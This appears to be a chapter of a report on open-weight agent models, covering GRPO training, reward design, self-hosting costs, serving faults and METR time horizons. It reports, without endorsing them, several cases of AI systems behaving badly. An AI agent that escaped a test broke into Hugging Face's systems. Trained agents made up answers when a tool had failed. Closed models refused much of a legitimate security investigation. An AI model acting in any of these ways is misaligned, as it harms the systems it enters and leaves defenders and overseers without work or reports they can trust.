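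Technical reports can't settle the matter, because a company that had broken another's terms would be unlikely to disclose it. Anthropic's account is specific, but Anthropic is a competitor and has not published its logs in full. If the accusation is right, some of the skill in these models came from closed ones, and better detection of fraudulent accounts might slow the development of their successors. It would not affect weights that people have already downloaded. The later stages of training also depend less on a teacher model, because the model being trained learns from its own attempts.

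### Attempts, rewards and GRPO

After imitation comes agentic reinforcement learning. The usual method for turning its rewards into changes to the weights is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. Older methods train a second network to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO saves the memory that this needs by having the model attempt the same task several times and comparing the attempts with one another. Attempt i receives the reward r_i, and its advantage is

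A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group.

Suppose a model tries eight times to fix a bug. Two attempts pass the tests and get a reward of 1, and the other six fail and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This is 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, for each success and −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58, for each failure. The training program then makes every token in the two successful attempts somewhat more likely and every token in the six failures somewhat less likely.

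GRPO limits the size of each change to keep a few lucky attempts from altering the model a great deal. It divides a token's new probability by its probability when the model made the attempt. In the reasoning stage of GLM-5's training, an update stopped rewarding further increases once this ratio reached 1.28, and further decreases once it fell to 0.8.

The advantages depend on how many of the eight attempts pass:

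| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training pushes the model strongly toward a rare success and strongly away from a rare failure. When all eight attempts have the same result, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero. (The denominator is zero too, so programmers add a tiny constant to it or set the advantage to zero.) The developer has then paid to run eight long attempts, but comparing them provides no training signal.

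This explains why imitation comes first. If every travel task were equally hard, a model that succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time would fail all eight attempts on more than 99 per cent of tasks, while one that succeeds 19.7 per cent of the time would do so on only about 17 per cent. Wu and colleagues then trained the 19.7 per cent model with GRPO in groups of eight, using just 1,000 invented requests, and the 7-billion-parameter model reached 62.8 per cent. The much larger Kimi K2.5, which had no special training for these tasks, scored below 15 per cent.

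This is also why developers select tasks by difficulty. Moonshot measured how often K2 could solve each problem in several tries and kept those of moderate difficulty. Zhipu chose mathematics and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models could. In that stage it used groups of 32 attempts, which are more likely to include a rare success than smaller groups. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a task fails all eight attempts in a group of eight about 92 per cent of the time, but fails all 32 in a group of 32 only about 72 per cent of the time. The larger group takes four times as much compute.

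Tasks that suit a model at the start of training become too easy as it improves, so *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generated new ones during training. One model read the agent's failed attempts and looked for recurring errors, such as choosing the wrong version of a product when several had similar names. A second model wrote new tasks that tested those errors, first carrying out a solution to make sure that one existed. On a simulated retail help desk, this raised the single-attempt success rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 66.4 to 74.9 per cent. Reinforcement learning on a broader set of invented tasks helped less. However, the researchers trained and tested the agent on the same kind of shop, so the gain may not carry over to other work.

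Some attempts also finish in minutes while others take hours, and expensive processors sit idle if they all have to wait for the slowest attempt. Moonshot pauses unfinished attempts and resumes them in the next round, on infrastructure that can run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. Zhipu has one group of machines produce attempts while another updates the weights. An attempt may then begin under one version of the model and end under a later one, so Zhipu discards attempts that started too many versions ago. It also leaves out attempts that failed because the sandbox crashed, since those failures give no information about the model's choices.

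*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot extended reinforcement learning to text and images together. The company published AgentENV, the software that runs its sandboxes, alongside K3. AgentENV runs many agents in parallel, each in its own small virtual machine, and carries the MIT licence (Open Source For You, *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Outsiders can therefore obtain much of the training software as well as the model.

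### One reward for hundreds of steps

GRPO gives an entire attempt a single advantage. As *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (Cheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) points out, every token the model wrote in that attempt therefore receives the same value. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps to move a project to a new database. It does everything correctly until step 290, when it deletes a settings file, and the tests fail. Training then discourages the 289 good steps as much as the bad one. If the agent spends 100 steps of another attempt on a pointless search but succeeds, training encourages the search.

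When all the steps in an attempt share one reward, training can reinforce useless steps in successes and discourage useful ones in failures. With enough attempts, these errors partly cancel out, because useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures. But longer attempts have more steps sharing the reward, so it takes more attempts to tell which steps mattered, and each attempt takes more compute. Researchers call the difficulty of telling which steps mattered the credit assignment problem.

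Zhou and colleagues gave each turn a separate reward. They built every task from a known correct sequence of tool calls, so a program could check after each turn whether the agent had made the calls required at that point. They then calculated each turn's advantage by comparing it with the same turn in the other attempts. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, but four of them get the first turn right. Under ordinary GRPO, the model learns nothing from this group. With a reward for each turn, the four correct first turns get an advantage of +1 for their own result, and the other four get −1. The method also credits a turn for later successes at half weight, but only if the turn itself was correct, so that a mistake isn't rewarded when the agent happens to recover from it.

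They tested the method on the multi-turn conversations in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls. Qwen3-8B scored 28.88 per cent before training, 35.25 per cent after ordinary GRPO and 37.50 per cent with a reward for each turn. Most of the gain therefore came from training in good environments, and rewarding each turn added 2.25 points. When they removed the credit for later turns, the score fell to 33.75 per cent, below ordinary GRPO. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the full method did no better than ordinary GRPO on this test, but it improved results on two others.

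This remedy needs a known correct sequence of calls for every task. An agent that takes a different route gets no reward for those turns, even if its route would have worked. That is tolerable for changing a booking, which can be done in only a few sensible ways, but a software bug may have dozens of good fixes, and nobody can list them all in advance.

Rewarding a model only at the end of a task may be less of a handicap than the argument suggests, at least for short tasks. Wu and colleagues compared a reward for complete success with one that also gave partial credit for each constraint the itinerary met. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 60.9 per cent with the first reward and 62.8 per cent with the second. But the trajectories they used for imitation averaged only nine tool calls, and the tasks in *ToolVerse* also have only a few turns. Neither experiment shows how well GRPO works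 on tasks with the hundreds of calls that developers advertise.

### Work that no test can check

A program can test whether a bug is fixed but not whether a market report is good. For tasks like the report, Moonshot had K2 grade its own answers. K2 wrote several answers to the same request, and a version of K2 acting as a critic compared them in pairs against written rubrics, some of which described tricks that should not earn a reward. Moonshot used the resulting ranking as the reward.

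A model that grades its own answers can end up reinforcing its existing biases. To guard against this, Moonshot kept training the critic on tasks with checkable results, hoping that better judgement on those tasks would carry over to others. It also added a separate check for answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. An agent's final message needs to be similarly accurate if nobody is going to inspect its work.

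In the general stage of its training, Zhipu combined scores from fixed rules, trained scoring models, and language models acting as judges. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what someone can write as a rule. Trained scoring models give steady results, but the model being trained can learn to earn high scores from them with superficial features. Language-model judges are harder to exploit but less consistent.

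*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026), by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, offers some evidence that combining a program's checks with a language model's judgment works. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 office-work trajectories selected in three ways. On APEX-Agents, a test of professional tasks, the model scored 11.2 when a language model chose the trajectories, 10.9 when a program did, and 15.4 when the selection gave equal weight to both their scores. The combination probably did better because a program misses poor arguments in a report with the right numbers, and a language model misses wrong numbers in a well-written report.

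### Further training by outsiders

Anyone with the weights can continue the training. The same researchers from Tencent and Fudan did this with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. They asked professionals to describe how they do their work, collected matching files from the web, and had models turn these into 16,665 tasks in 40 fields. Each task came with an average of 42 files to search. They then trained the Qwen models to imitate scored attempts at the tasks, without reinforcement learning.

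| Model | GDPval before | GDPval after | APEX-Agents before | APEX-Agents after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | 45.5 | 73.6 | 5.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 79.4 | 82.4 | 25.7 | 29.9 |

GDPval, like APEX-Agents, tests professional work. The large gain in the first row started from a base model, which had not been through the developer's later stages of training. Qwen3.5-27B had already been through those stages, and it gained only 3 to 4 points. These results suggest that an outside group can do much of a developer's agent training by itself, and can slightly improve a model that the developer has already finished. That slight improvement lifted Qwen3.5-27B above Alibaba's own Qwen3.5-397B, which scored 79.7 on GDPval.

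A moderately funded group can also afford reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 32 Nvidia A100 processors, a type that was already several years old. A company could easily rent that many, but a hobbyist could not. Their experiments also suggest that a greater variety of training environments helps. When they increased the number of environments from 100 to 422, Qwen3-8B's score on τ²-Bench, a test of simulated customer service, rose from 27.33 to 32.37 per cent.

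A trained agent may also work best in the harness used to record its training data. The Tencent and Fudan team trained one model on 8,000 trajectories recorded in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, and another on 8,000 recorded in OpenClaw, an open-source one. The first model scored 24.2 to the second's 16.1 on a test run in Claude Code, but the second led by 6.2 points on a test run in OpenClaw. Each model had evidently learned how to use a particular harness as well as how to do the tasks. People who download an agent model usually choose their own harness, so they may lose several points without knowing it.

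### When the tools change

Companies often rename their tools' functions, withdraw old ones and change the format of the results. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect agents trained on a fixed set of tools. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B by imitation and another with GRPO on simple tasks, such as looking up places and doing calculations, until both did almost perfectly, and then changed the tools.

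One test kept a familiar tool's name but changed its description to forbid its use. In another, a tool returned a message that it was obsolete and named its replacement. A third reversed the order in which the agent had to use two tools, and a fourth made a necessary tool fail permanently, with no replacement. The model trained by imitation did badly on all four. It tended to choose tools by name and ignore their descriptions. When a tool's message named a replacement, the model often continued as if the original call had worked.

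After 800 steps of imitation training, the model's accuracy was about 50 points below normal when a description forbade using the tool, and 45 points below when a tool redirected the model. The untrained model lost about 30 and 9 points, respectively. Imitation improved the model's performance on its practice tasks but made it less able to handle unexpected situations.

The model trained with GRPO performed much better. It read descriptions, followed redirections, and used a new shortcut when one became available, probably because it had lost rewards during training whenever it ignored a tool's response. But it also did badly when the order of the tools was reversed, and it rarely reported that a task was impossible. When the necessary tool failed, the model trained by imitation usually gave an answer without mentioning the failure, while the GRPO model often noted that the tool was unavailable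 and then made up an answer anyway.

Lv and colleagues blame the rewards. Every training task had a solution, so an answer could earn a reward and a refusal never did. The large developers may have the same problem, since they also try to remove tasks that can't be solved. Zhipu selected difficult problems that stronger models could solve, and Zhou and colleagues discarded any task that no model solved in eight attempts. This filtering avoids wasted attempts, but it gives the model little practice at stopping and reporting that a job can't be done. A person watching the agent would probably notice an invented result, but an unattended agent could base the rest of its work on it.

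Further training can at least partly correct the effect. Lv and colleagues rewrote part of the imitation data to show an agent responding sensibly when tools failed, changed names or redirected it. After 800 steps on this mixture, the model lost only about 4 points when a description prohibited using a tool and 5 when a tool redirected it. It correctly refused 99.6 per cent of the tasks that a broken tool had made impossible, up from 0.2 per cent. Nearly all of that improvement came from examples of refusal. The researchers did not report whether the model also began to refuse tasks it could have done.

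The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a narrow set of artificial tools. K2 practised with over 23,000 tools, which should make it harder to rely on memorised names. But more tools alone would not teach a model to give up if every practice task still has a solution.

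## Running an agent without a provider

Someone who wants to run an agent without a provider needs a copy of the weights, a machine with enough memory to hold them, a harness and a serving program. The serving program loads the weights, turns each request into tokens, generates the reply and picks out any tool calls in it. Free serving programs such as vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp can run most open-weight models. The machine determines which model the operator can use and accounts for most of the agent's cost. The serving program gets less attention, but mistakes in it can make a good model perform badly.

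### Memory

A model's context takes up memory as well as its weights. To write a new token, a model uses intermediate results for every token already in its context. The serving program stores these results so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, and it grows with the context:

memory = parameters × bits ÷ 8 + tokens in context × cache per token

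The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At four bits, a 27-billion-parameter model needs 13.5 GB and Kimi K3 needs 1.4 TB, before any cache. The actual files are somewhat larger. The cloud company Hyperstack measured K3's at 1,561 GB. Moonshot kept the attention layers and several other parts at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*.

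Hessling measured the memory use of a five-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 GB. The model took up 19 GB on disk and 22.1 GB once loaded with a context of 65,536 tokens, so the cache and working space needed about 3 GB, or at most 47 kilobytes per token. If Qwen3.8-27B is similar, its full standard context of 262,144 tokens needs up to 12.4 GB. With 13.5 GB of weights, the total is about 26 GB, which is too much for a 24 GB card but fits in 32 GB. A four-bit version on Hugging Face, gittensor-model-hub's *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4-RTX5090*, is made for this card and context length.

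K3's cache is small for such a large model. Only 24 of its 93 layers keep a record of every token, while the rest keep a running summary of fixed size. The dimensions SemiAnalysis lists imply that the cache for a full million-token context takes up a little under 30 GB, about 2 per cent of the size of the weights. But a context that fits in memory may still be too long for the model to use well. Mozilla cites a test in which models had to find several facts hidden in a million tokens of text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 41 per cent, and Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent.

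The table shows machines that can hold these models. Each rent is the typical price per processor on 14 November 2026, multiplied by the number of processors. The prices come from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which tracks two rental marketplaces.

| Hardware | Memory | Typical rent per hour | What it can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 3090 | 24 GB | $0.20 | A 27B model at four bits, with a shorter context |
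| One RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $0.67 | A 27B model at four bits, with 262,144 tokens |
| One GB10 | 119 GB | $0.37 | A 27B model at four bits, with a million tokens |
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | $23 | GLM-5 at four bits |
| Eight B300s | 2.2 TB | $85 | Kimi K3 |

The GB10 is the chip in Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. A user on Nvidia's developer forum reported in *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound* that one Spark could hold the model and a cache of 2.56 million tokens.

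Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for companies serving K3 to many users at once. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes a single server with eight B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs as the easiest way to run it. The rental company Runpod, in *Deploying Kimi K3 in 4 bit on a single 8xB300 pod*, considers such a server suitable for testing and for internal use by a few people. Hyperstack got K3 working on 32 older H100s for $64 an hour, although H100s were not on vLLM's list of supported processors. A company that can rent one very expensive server can therefore run K3, but it is still far too expensive for most individuals.

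### Speed

A dense model has to read all its weights from memory for every token it generates, so memory bandwidth usually limits its speed. An RTX 5090 can read about 1,800 GB per second. That limits Hessling's 19 GB model to about 95 tokens per second, and Hessling measured an average of 55.

Speculative decoding can get past this limit. A small, fast model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each read of the weights produces several tokens if the predictions are good. *Inference & Performance* (2026) cites a benchmark of 206 tokens per second for a 27-billion-parameter model using this method on one RTX 5090, and measured 286 in its own test on two cards. On 16,000-token documents, the two cards averaged only 156 tokens per second with reasoning switched on. Agents often work with long contexts, so the lower figure is probably a better guide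 for them.

The DGX Spark has far more memory than an RTX 5090 but reads it much more slowly, at about 273 GB per second. Without speculative decoding, a dense 27-billion-parameter model at four bits can therefore generate at most 20 tokens per second on it. Qwen4-35B-A3B should run much faster because it reads only about 1.5 GB of weights per token. At its low rent, the Spark is therefore better value for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones.

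### The cost of one agent for a day

A rented machine costs the same whether the agent works or waits, so the cost per task depends on how many tasks the agent completes. Suppose a task takes 50 calls to the model. The first prompt is 10,000 tokens, and at each call the model writes 1,000 tokens and then receives a tool result of 1,000 tokens. The model writes 50,000 tokens per task, which takes about 15 minutes at 55 tokens per second. With five more minutes for reading prompts and running tools, the agent completes three tasks an hour, or 72 a day.

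Renting an RTX 5090 typically costs about $16 a day, or 22 cents per task, which is less than a single AutoGPT step could cost in 2023. Renting eight B300s to run K3 costs about $2,040 a day, or $28 per task if K3 also writes 55 tokens per second for one user.

Hosting companies charge by the token, and the harness resends the whole history at every call. By the last call the prompt has grown to 108,000 tokens, and the 50 prompts together contain 2.95 million, most of which the host has already processed. SemiAnalysis lists Moonshot's prices for K3 as $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 for repeated input and $15 for output. At those prices the task costs about $1.93. Repeated input costs the most, at roughly 85 cents for 2,842,000 tokens, followed by 75 cents for 50,000 tokens of output and 32 cents for 108,000 tokens of new input.

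A rough guide to the price of a small hosted model is $0.40 per million tokens, Mozilla's figure for models of GPT-4's class (Carey, *Mozilla Report*, 2026). At that price, the task costs 18 cents if the host charges a tenth as much for repeated text.

| | 27B model, one RTX 5090 | Kimi K3, eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per day | $16 | $2,040 |
| Self-hosted cost per task | $0.22 | $28 |
| Hosted cost per task | $0.18 | $1.93 |
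| Hosted cost per day, 72 tasks | $13 | $139 |

Renting a graphics card to run the small model costs about as much as paying a host. Once bought, a card is cheaper to run than to rent. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, so a full day's electricity costs about $2 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running a single K3 agent on a rented server costs about fifteen times as much as running it on Moonshot's service.

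That ratio depends on rents, which were volatile in late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of computing power. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November, which is close to the figure used here even after that week's drop. If the rent halved, one self-hosted K3 agent would still cost about seven times the hosted price.

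Sharing the server among agents quickly lowers the cost per task, because the serving program can process several agents' requests in the same pass. At these prices, a K3 server breaks even with Moonshot's service at about 1,060 tasks a day, or 15 agents working around the clock. Large companies can easily reach that volume. According to Carey, the payments company Stripe cut its costs by 73 per cent after moving to open models on vLLM, and it uses them to handle 50 million requests a day.

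An agent that had to cover its own hardware rental would need to earn about $480 a month to keep running on the RTX 5090, or about $61,000 a month on the B300s.

### What a smaller machine gives up

Mozilla compared the best models for different sizes of machine on the Intelligence Index, which combines many test results into one score. On 1 September 2026, the best model for a single server was ten points below the top score, and the best for a single GPU was 23 points below. Mozilla evidently does not count K3 as a one-server model, since it puts the best open model three points behind the leading closed model.

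The 23-point gap is the relevant one for most agents that nobody else can switch off. It may have narrowed since September, as Alibaba has released Qwen4-35B-A3B. The index also covers much besides agentic work, such as scientific knowledge, which a small model has less room to store but an agent can often look up. On the other hand, the scores are for models that have been set up correctly, and many models are set up incorrectly.

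### How a server can spoil a good model

Moonshot built a test called the K2 Vendor Verifier to check whether other companies were running Kimi K2 properly. The test sends a server several thousand requests, many of which call for a tool, and counts the valid tool calls that come back. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid calls and no invalid ones from 4,000 requests. A developer who ran the same test on the same model with vLLM got only 218 valid calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how the developer traced the shortfall to three faults, none of them in the weights.

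The first fault, which caused most of the failures, was in the use of the chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the exact text format used in the model's training. The text should end with a marker that opens the model's turn, but Kimi's template added the marker only if the serving program turned on the setting `add_generation_prompt`. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the settings that a template explicitly declares, and Kimi's did not declare this one. So the prompt stopped right after the user's message, no error was reported, and the model often continued the text when it should have called a tool.

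The second fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. A message that consists only of a tool call has no ordinary text, and vLLM converted that empty text into a list containing an empty item. The template was written for plain text, so it printed the list into the prompt, including the brackets, and this stray code interfered with the model's responses.

The third fault was in the parser, the part of the serving program that finds tool calls in the model's output. Kimi K2 labels each call with an identifier such as `functions.search:2`. If the conversation contained identifiers in another style, perhaps because a different model had written the earlier turns, K2 sometimes imitated them and wrote `search:2`. The parser couldn't find the dot it expected, so it discarded an otherwise valid call. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming all old identifiers before the model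 sees them.

Because a reply without a tool call ends the turn, these faults would often have stopped an agent on this server at its first step. Its owner could easily have concluded that K2 was a poor agent.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000, out of 1,325 attempted. Some of the invalid calls were to tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available for the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to naming only tools on the current list. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. About 18 per cent of the model's calls still came where none was expected in the test, and it missed about 15 per cent of the expected calls.

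People who download a model do not get these additions with the weights, and they get later fixes only if they download the files again. Anyone who kept an early copy of K2, for example, still has the faulty template.

### Settings, reasoning and compression

After Moonshot released K2 Thinking, users kept reporting test scores below the official ones. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of these cases to the wrong decoding settings. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these settings control how the serving program picks one. Temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens, and top-p excludes the least likely ones. Moonshot tested K2 Thinking with a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, and now enforces those values on its own service whenever the model reasons.

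The service also checks that the harness has passed back the model's earlier reasoning, but a self-hosted server doesn't have to. A harness written for models that don't reason may delete the reasoning to save space, which can destabilise a model like K3.

Quantization is harder to judge because its effects depend on the method and the task. The forum user with the DGX Spark compared a four-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B with the original on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and found a loss of only 0.57 percentage points. But a multiple-choice answer is very short, while an agent writes tens of thousands of tokens, and a slightly wrong file name early on can spoil everything that follows. Moonshot says short tests hide the damage from quantization, so its checks include a mathematics test with very long answers.

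### The same weights at different companies

Commercial hosts make these mistakes too. In August 2025 the software developer Willison discussed a comparison of companies hosting OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Scores on the same mathematics test ranged from 93.3 per cent at the best hosts to 80 per cent at a weaker one and 36.7 per cent at a company that offered compressed models. Willison noted that even knowing how many bits a host uses may not be enough to predict how well the model will perform. Willison considers tool calling especially vulnerable, because developers train each model on its own conventions and a host may not follow them exactly.

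Moonshot AI reported similar results for its own models. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* described significant differences between hosts in how well K2 called tools, and after testing many hosts, Moonshot concluded that gaps between official and outside services were widespread. Moonshot sells access to its models, so it benefits if customers distrust other hosts. But it also published the test, so those hosts can check its claims, and it helps the developers of vLLM and SGLang fix the causes.

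OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many hosting companies. Its *Provider Variance* found that, in actual use, how often and how accurately a model called tools varied between hosts significantly more than standard benchmarks suggested. OpenRouter released only a sample of its data, but the finding is plausible because real conversations contain far more oddities than test questions do, such as tool calls left over from another model.

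An operator can test for all this before trusting an agent with anything important. Moonshot's full set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. A hosting company can run that, but someone with one graphics card needs a smaller test, which should at least check that tool calls arrive intact and that reasoning carries over from one call to the next.

These differences also affect how to read test scores for open models. Developers usually run their tests on a server they set up themselves. A self-hosted copy with the same weights may do worse, so a developer's score is closer to the best an operator can hope for than to what most operators will get.

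### Why open models reach production less often

Problems of this kind may help explain why developers are less likely to run open models than closed ones in production, meaning in a finished service that people rely on. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, with half using both. Among those who used open models, 51 per cent ran them in production, compared with 63 per cent for closed models.

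Poor performance was one of the least common complaints about open models:

| Difficulty | Share of developers who reported it |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
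| No major difficulties | 12% |

Mozilla also compared developers who had stopped using open models with those who still used them. The two groups mentioned cost and compliance about equally often, but those who had stopped were more likely to mention operational problems, which Carey lists as integration, maintenance and complexity. So cost is the most common complaint, but it doesn't seem to be why developers stop.

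SlashData concludes that the tools around open models hold them back more than the models do. Its best evidence is that the gap in production rates between closed and open models widens with company size. Among professional developers, the rate for closed models was 54 per cent at small businesses and 73 per cent at large enterprises, while the rate for open models was 53 and 57 per cent. If the obstacle were money or expertise, large companies should have overcome it.

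There are other possible explanations. Open models are free to download, so developers may try them for more projects that were never likely to reach production. Large companies may also prefer closed models because they come with contracts, support and security certificates. Some developers who blame operational problems may have misidentified the cause, and a few of the 17 per cent who complained about performance may really have had a faulty template.

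The survey is also weak evidence of how many developers self-host, because developers often use open models through hosting companies. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens through OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and all of that traffic went to hosts. Open-weight models are clearly popular, but most available figures do not separate people who run the weights themselves from people who rent access to them.

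### Personal agents on local models

OpenClaw is a personal agent whose harness runs on the user's computer. The user sends it requests through messaging apps, and it can work with files, browse the web and run commands. Like AutoGPT, it is open source and often uses a hosted model, in which case only the harness runs locally. But OpenClaw users can switch to a local model trained to call tools, which most AutoGPT users could not do in 2023.

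Privacy and control are stronger reasons than cost to run a personal agent on a local model. A rented RTX 5090 costs $16 a day, even if the agent is idle for most of it. If the agent does ten tasks a day of the kind described above, a small hosted model costs under $2 a day and hosted K3 about $19. A local model makes financial sense mainly for someone who already owns a suitable card. But the agent may read its owner's email, calendar and documents, and with a local model none of that has to go to an AI company.

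The small local model also has to handle everything OpenClaw puts in its prompt, including tool descriptions, notes from earlier conversations and the material it is reading. On a 24 GB card, the memory left for the cache limits how much of this the model can keep. A model that has not been trained in OpenClaw may also do somewhat worse there, as the Tencent and Fudan experiment suggested.

### Hugging Face's investigation of an intrusion

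Hugging Face had an unusually strong reason to run its own model in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into part of its internal systems. The agent later turned out to be running on OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. It left a log of more than 17,000 events, too many for people to read quickly, so Hugging Face decided to have language models analyse the log.

Hugging Face first tried leading closed models through their developers' services. The analysis meant sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests. Those systems could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused a large part of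 the work.

Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Analysis agents went through the full log to reconstruct the order of events, identify which passwords and access keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the attack code and stolen credentials inside the company.

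The model was quantized to four bits, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. If GLM-5.2 is about the size of GLM-5, its four-bit weights take up roughly 372 GB and fit on eight H100s, which rent for about $23 an hour. The job therefore did not need the largest open model or a very large cluster, and the model could still do demanding technical work after quantization.

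This is good evidence that a self-hosted model can be useful in a real emergency, but weaker evidence that it can work without supervision. Hugging Face's security staff directed the investigation and could check the agents' conclusions against the log. The company also has plenty of hardware and employs people who work with open models every day. It has not published a comparison with another model or a count of the agents' mistakes.

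In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) argues that the case showed restrictions on closed models can leave defenders worse off than attackers. He notes that open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 appear to have no such restrictions, and that users could probably train away any that existed. The lack of restrictions is just as useful to attackers, and Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

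Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. The history of K2 on vLLM is a good reason to vet the model early. A security team that installs a model for the first time during an attack could lose hours to a broken chat template, or get an incomplete analysis without realising the server had dropped some of the tool calls.

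## How long a task the models can finish

Researchers measure the length of an agent's tasks by how long they take people. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports the length of task that an agent finishes in half of its attempts. By that measure, GPT-4 could handle tasks of about five minutes when people built AutoGPT on it in 2023. Kimi K2 Thinking reached about an hour in November 2025, and the best closed models of late 2026 reach about a working week. METR had tested few open-weight models by August 2026, so most of the evidence on that year's open-weight releases comes from other tests.

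### METR's time horizon

METR uses more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt can't distort much. Where METR has no reliable human times, it mostly uses experts' estimates. The agent attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating.

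METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success for a task of any length:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50 per cent, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80 per cent chance.

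DeepSeek-R1, for example, had a 50 per cent horizon of 26.9 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 4.3 minutes, which makes b about 0.76. By this curve, R1 would finish 24 per cent of two-hour tasks and 10 per cent of eight-hour ones, but would fail a fifth of tasks that take a person 4.3 minutes. The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a model can occasionally finish a task far longer than its 50 per cent horizon and still be unreliable on much shorter ones.

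The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. According to METR, agents typically complete tasks several times faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only half an hour for a task that takes a person two hours. An agent that runs all night may be working slowly on an easy task. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

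The 50 per cent chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who finds out which tasks an agent can do may therefore get much better results than the average.

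Real work is usually harder for an agent than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and don't depend on earlier conversations or knowledge of a particular company's code. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It compares the times people take on its tasks to those of a new hire or freelancer.

### Open-weight models in 2025

In June 2025 METR published results for six DeepSeek and Qwen models. The table adds Kimi K2 Thinking, which METR measured that November, and three closed models for comparison. The brackets show METR's range of uncertainty.

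| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | Mar 2023 | 5 min (2–10) | 1 min |
| Qwen2-72B | Jun 2024 | 2 min (1–5) | 25 sec |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 2024 | 5 min (2–11) | 56 sec |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 18 min (9–35) | 4 min |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 27 min (14–51) | 4 min |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Mar 2025 | 23 min (11–42) | 5 min |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 min (13–64) | 4 min |
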